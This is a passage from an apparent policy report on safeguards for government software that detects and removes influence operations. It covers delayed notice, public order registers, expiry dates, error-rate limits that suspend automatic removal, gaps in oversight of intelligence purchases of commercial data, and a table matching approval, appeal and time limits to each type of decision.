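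Notifying people is riskier when the state is only watching them, because telling a foreign agent about an investigation could end it. The state could delay notice until the danger has passed, with an independent overseer approving each extension so that the delay doesn't become permanent.

Governments could also publish their orders in a public register, which would make it much harder to dispute basic facts such as how many orders there were. The register could list each order's issuing authority, legal ground, date and platform, and whether anyone appealed. It could leave out the content, since publishing that would repeat slanders and private information and could give an obscure fake the attention its makers wanted. Journalists and researchers could apply to see the rest.

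Expiry dates force officials to justify a decision again if they want to keep it. They suit threat ratings especially well, because a person's name can stay in a database long after the reason for listing it has gone. But renewal can become routine, as with the EU's ban on RT. Requiring new evidence, and a different official to assess it, would make renewal less automatic.

### When should a system stop?

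A government could set an error limit in advance and suspend automatic action when an audit shows that the system has passed it. Suppose the limit is 5% wrongful removals:

| Wrongful orders in a sample of 1,000 | Estimated range | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.9% to 4.1% | Continues |
| 55 | 4.1% to 6.9% | Draws a larger sample, because the result is unclear |
| 70 | 5.4% to 8.6% | Suspends automatic removal |

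An adversary might try to trigger a suspension. It could flood the system with harmless posts that resemble its own, wait for the error rate to rise, and start its real campaign once removals had stopped. Suspension should therefore end only the software's power to act. The software could keep sorting posts for human reviewers, and the agency could bring in extra staff from a reserve list.

Officials will be tempted to raise the limit during a crisis, when mistakes are also most likely. Someone outside the agency should have to approve any change, and the approval should expire within days.

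### Oversight of secret systems

Many of these safeguards depend on someone outside the agency being able to see how it works. For intelligence services, that job falls to specialised oversight bodies. Interface surveyed overseers from eleven democracies about data that intelligence services buy from companies, such as phone locations collected for advertising, and received ten detailed written answers. The countries included some with the world's most extensive rules on intelligence:

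- All but one delegation said that nobody has to tell them when an agency signs a new contract.
- In only two countries does an independent body have to approve purchases in advance.
- Most could inspect how agencies share data with partners, but none had inspected transfers of bought data.
- Interface's summary says that none could block a contract, while its findings chapter says that almost all lacked this power.

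In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had been without a quorum since February 2025, so it couldn't approve new projects.

The survey didn't cover software that detects influence operations, but the same gaps could affect it. A government can pay a company to monitor social media and keep the data on the company's own servers, where an overseer may have no right of access. Even an overseer with access may be unable to tell why the software flagged someone. Interface recommends giving oversight bodies full access to systems and logs, a list of every database the services can use, and the power to demand information from companies. One body in the survey can already compel companies to help, which surprised most of the others at the workshop.

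A contract for a system that rates the speech of millions of people is important enough for overseers to read. Some overseers doubted that reading contracts was worth the effort, because they worried about slowing down the services or said they had too few staff. Those concerns are fair for minor purchases.

Even so, outside overseers with access to secret material can expose problems without revealing operational details. All ten bodies that answered could read internal rules on bought data, and eight had investigated such rules or the laws behind them. Norway's oversight committee concluded that the country's intelligence service was buying communications data unlawfully, and said so publicly without naming the companies. After repeated criticism, the defence ministry said it would apply the same procedures to these purchases as to openly available information, which falls short of the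 clear legal basis the committee wanted.

### Matching safeguards to decisions

Applying every safeguard to every decision would waste reviewers' time on choices that do little harm. The strictest rules should apply where a mistake is hardest to undo. One workable arrangement would be:

| Decision | What software may settle alone | Who approves | Notice and appeal | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
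| Threat assessment: ranking posts for analysts | The order of the list | Nobody, but analysts also read a random sample from lower down | Public error rates, with no notice for each post | Delete personal data within a few months |
| Threat assessment: listing a named person or outlet as a threat | Nothing | Two officials, one of whom hasn't seen the score | Notice once it is safe, with an overseer approving any delay | Lapses after six months without new evidence |
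| Takedown: exact copies of an illegal original | Removal | An official who has examined the original | Immediate notice and a quick appeal to a person | Ends when the order on the original ends |
| Takedown: a new post or account | At most a short hold | A reviewer with time to check, and a judge for a permanent block on a news outlet | Immediate notice, reasons and appeal | The hold lapses within a day unless someone confirms it |
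| Attribution: a public accusation or sanctions | Nothing | Ministers, after analysts have found evidence of another kind | A chance to answer, and access to a court | Regular review of sanctions, and a public correction if the evidence fails |

Random audits would apply to every row of the table. Attribution software also needs to be tested on unfamiliar operations, because the state will make too few accusations for a random sample of them to reveal much.

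The slowest steps in the table apply to accusations, sanctions and permanent blocks, which can usually wait. A hostile state works under none of these restrictions, but that does not mean it will always be faster.
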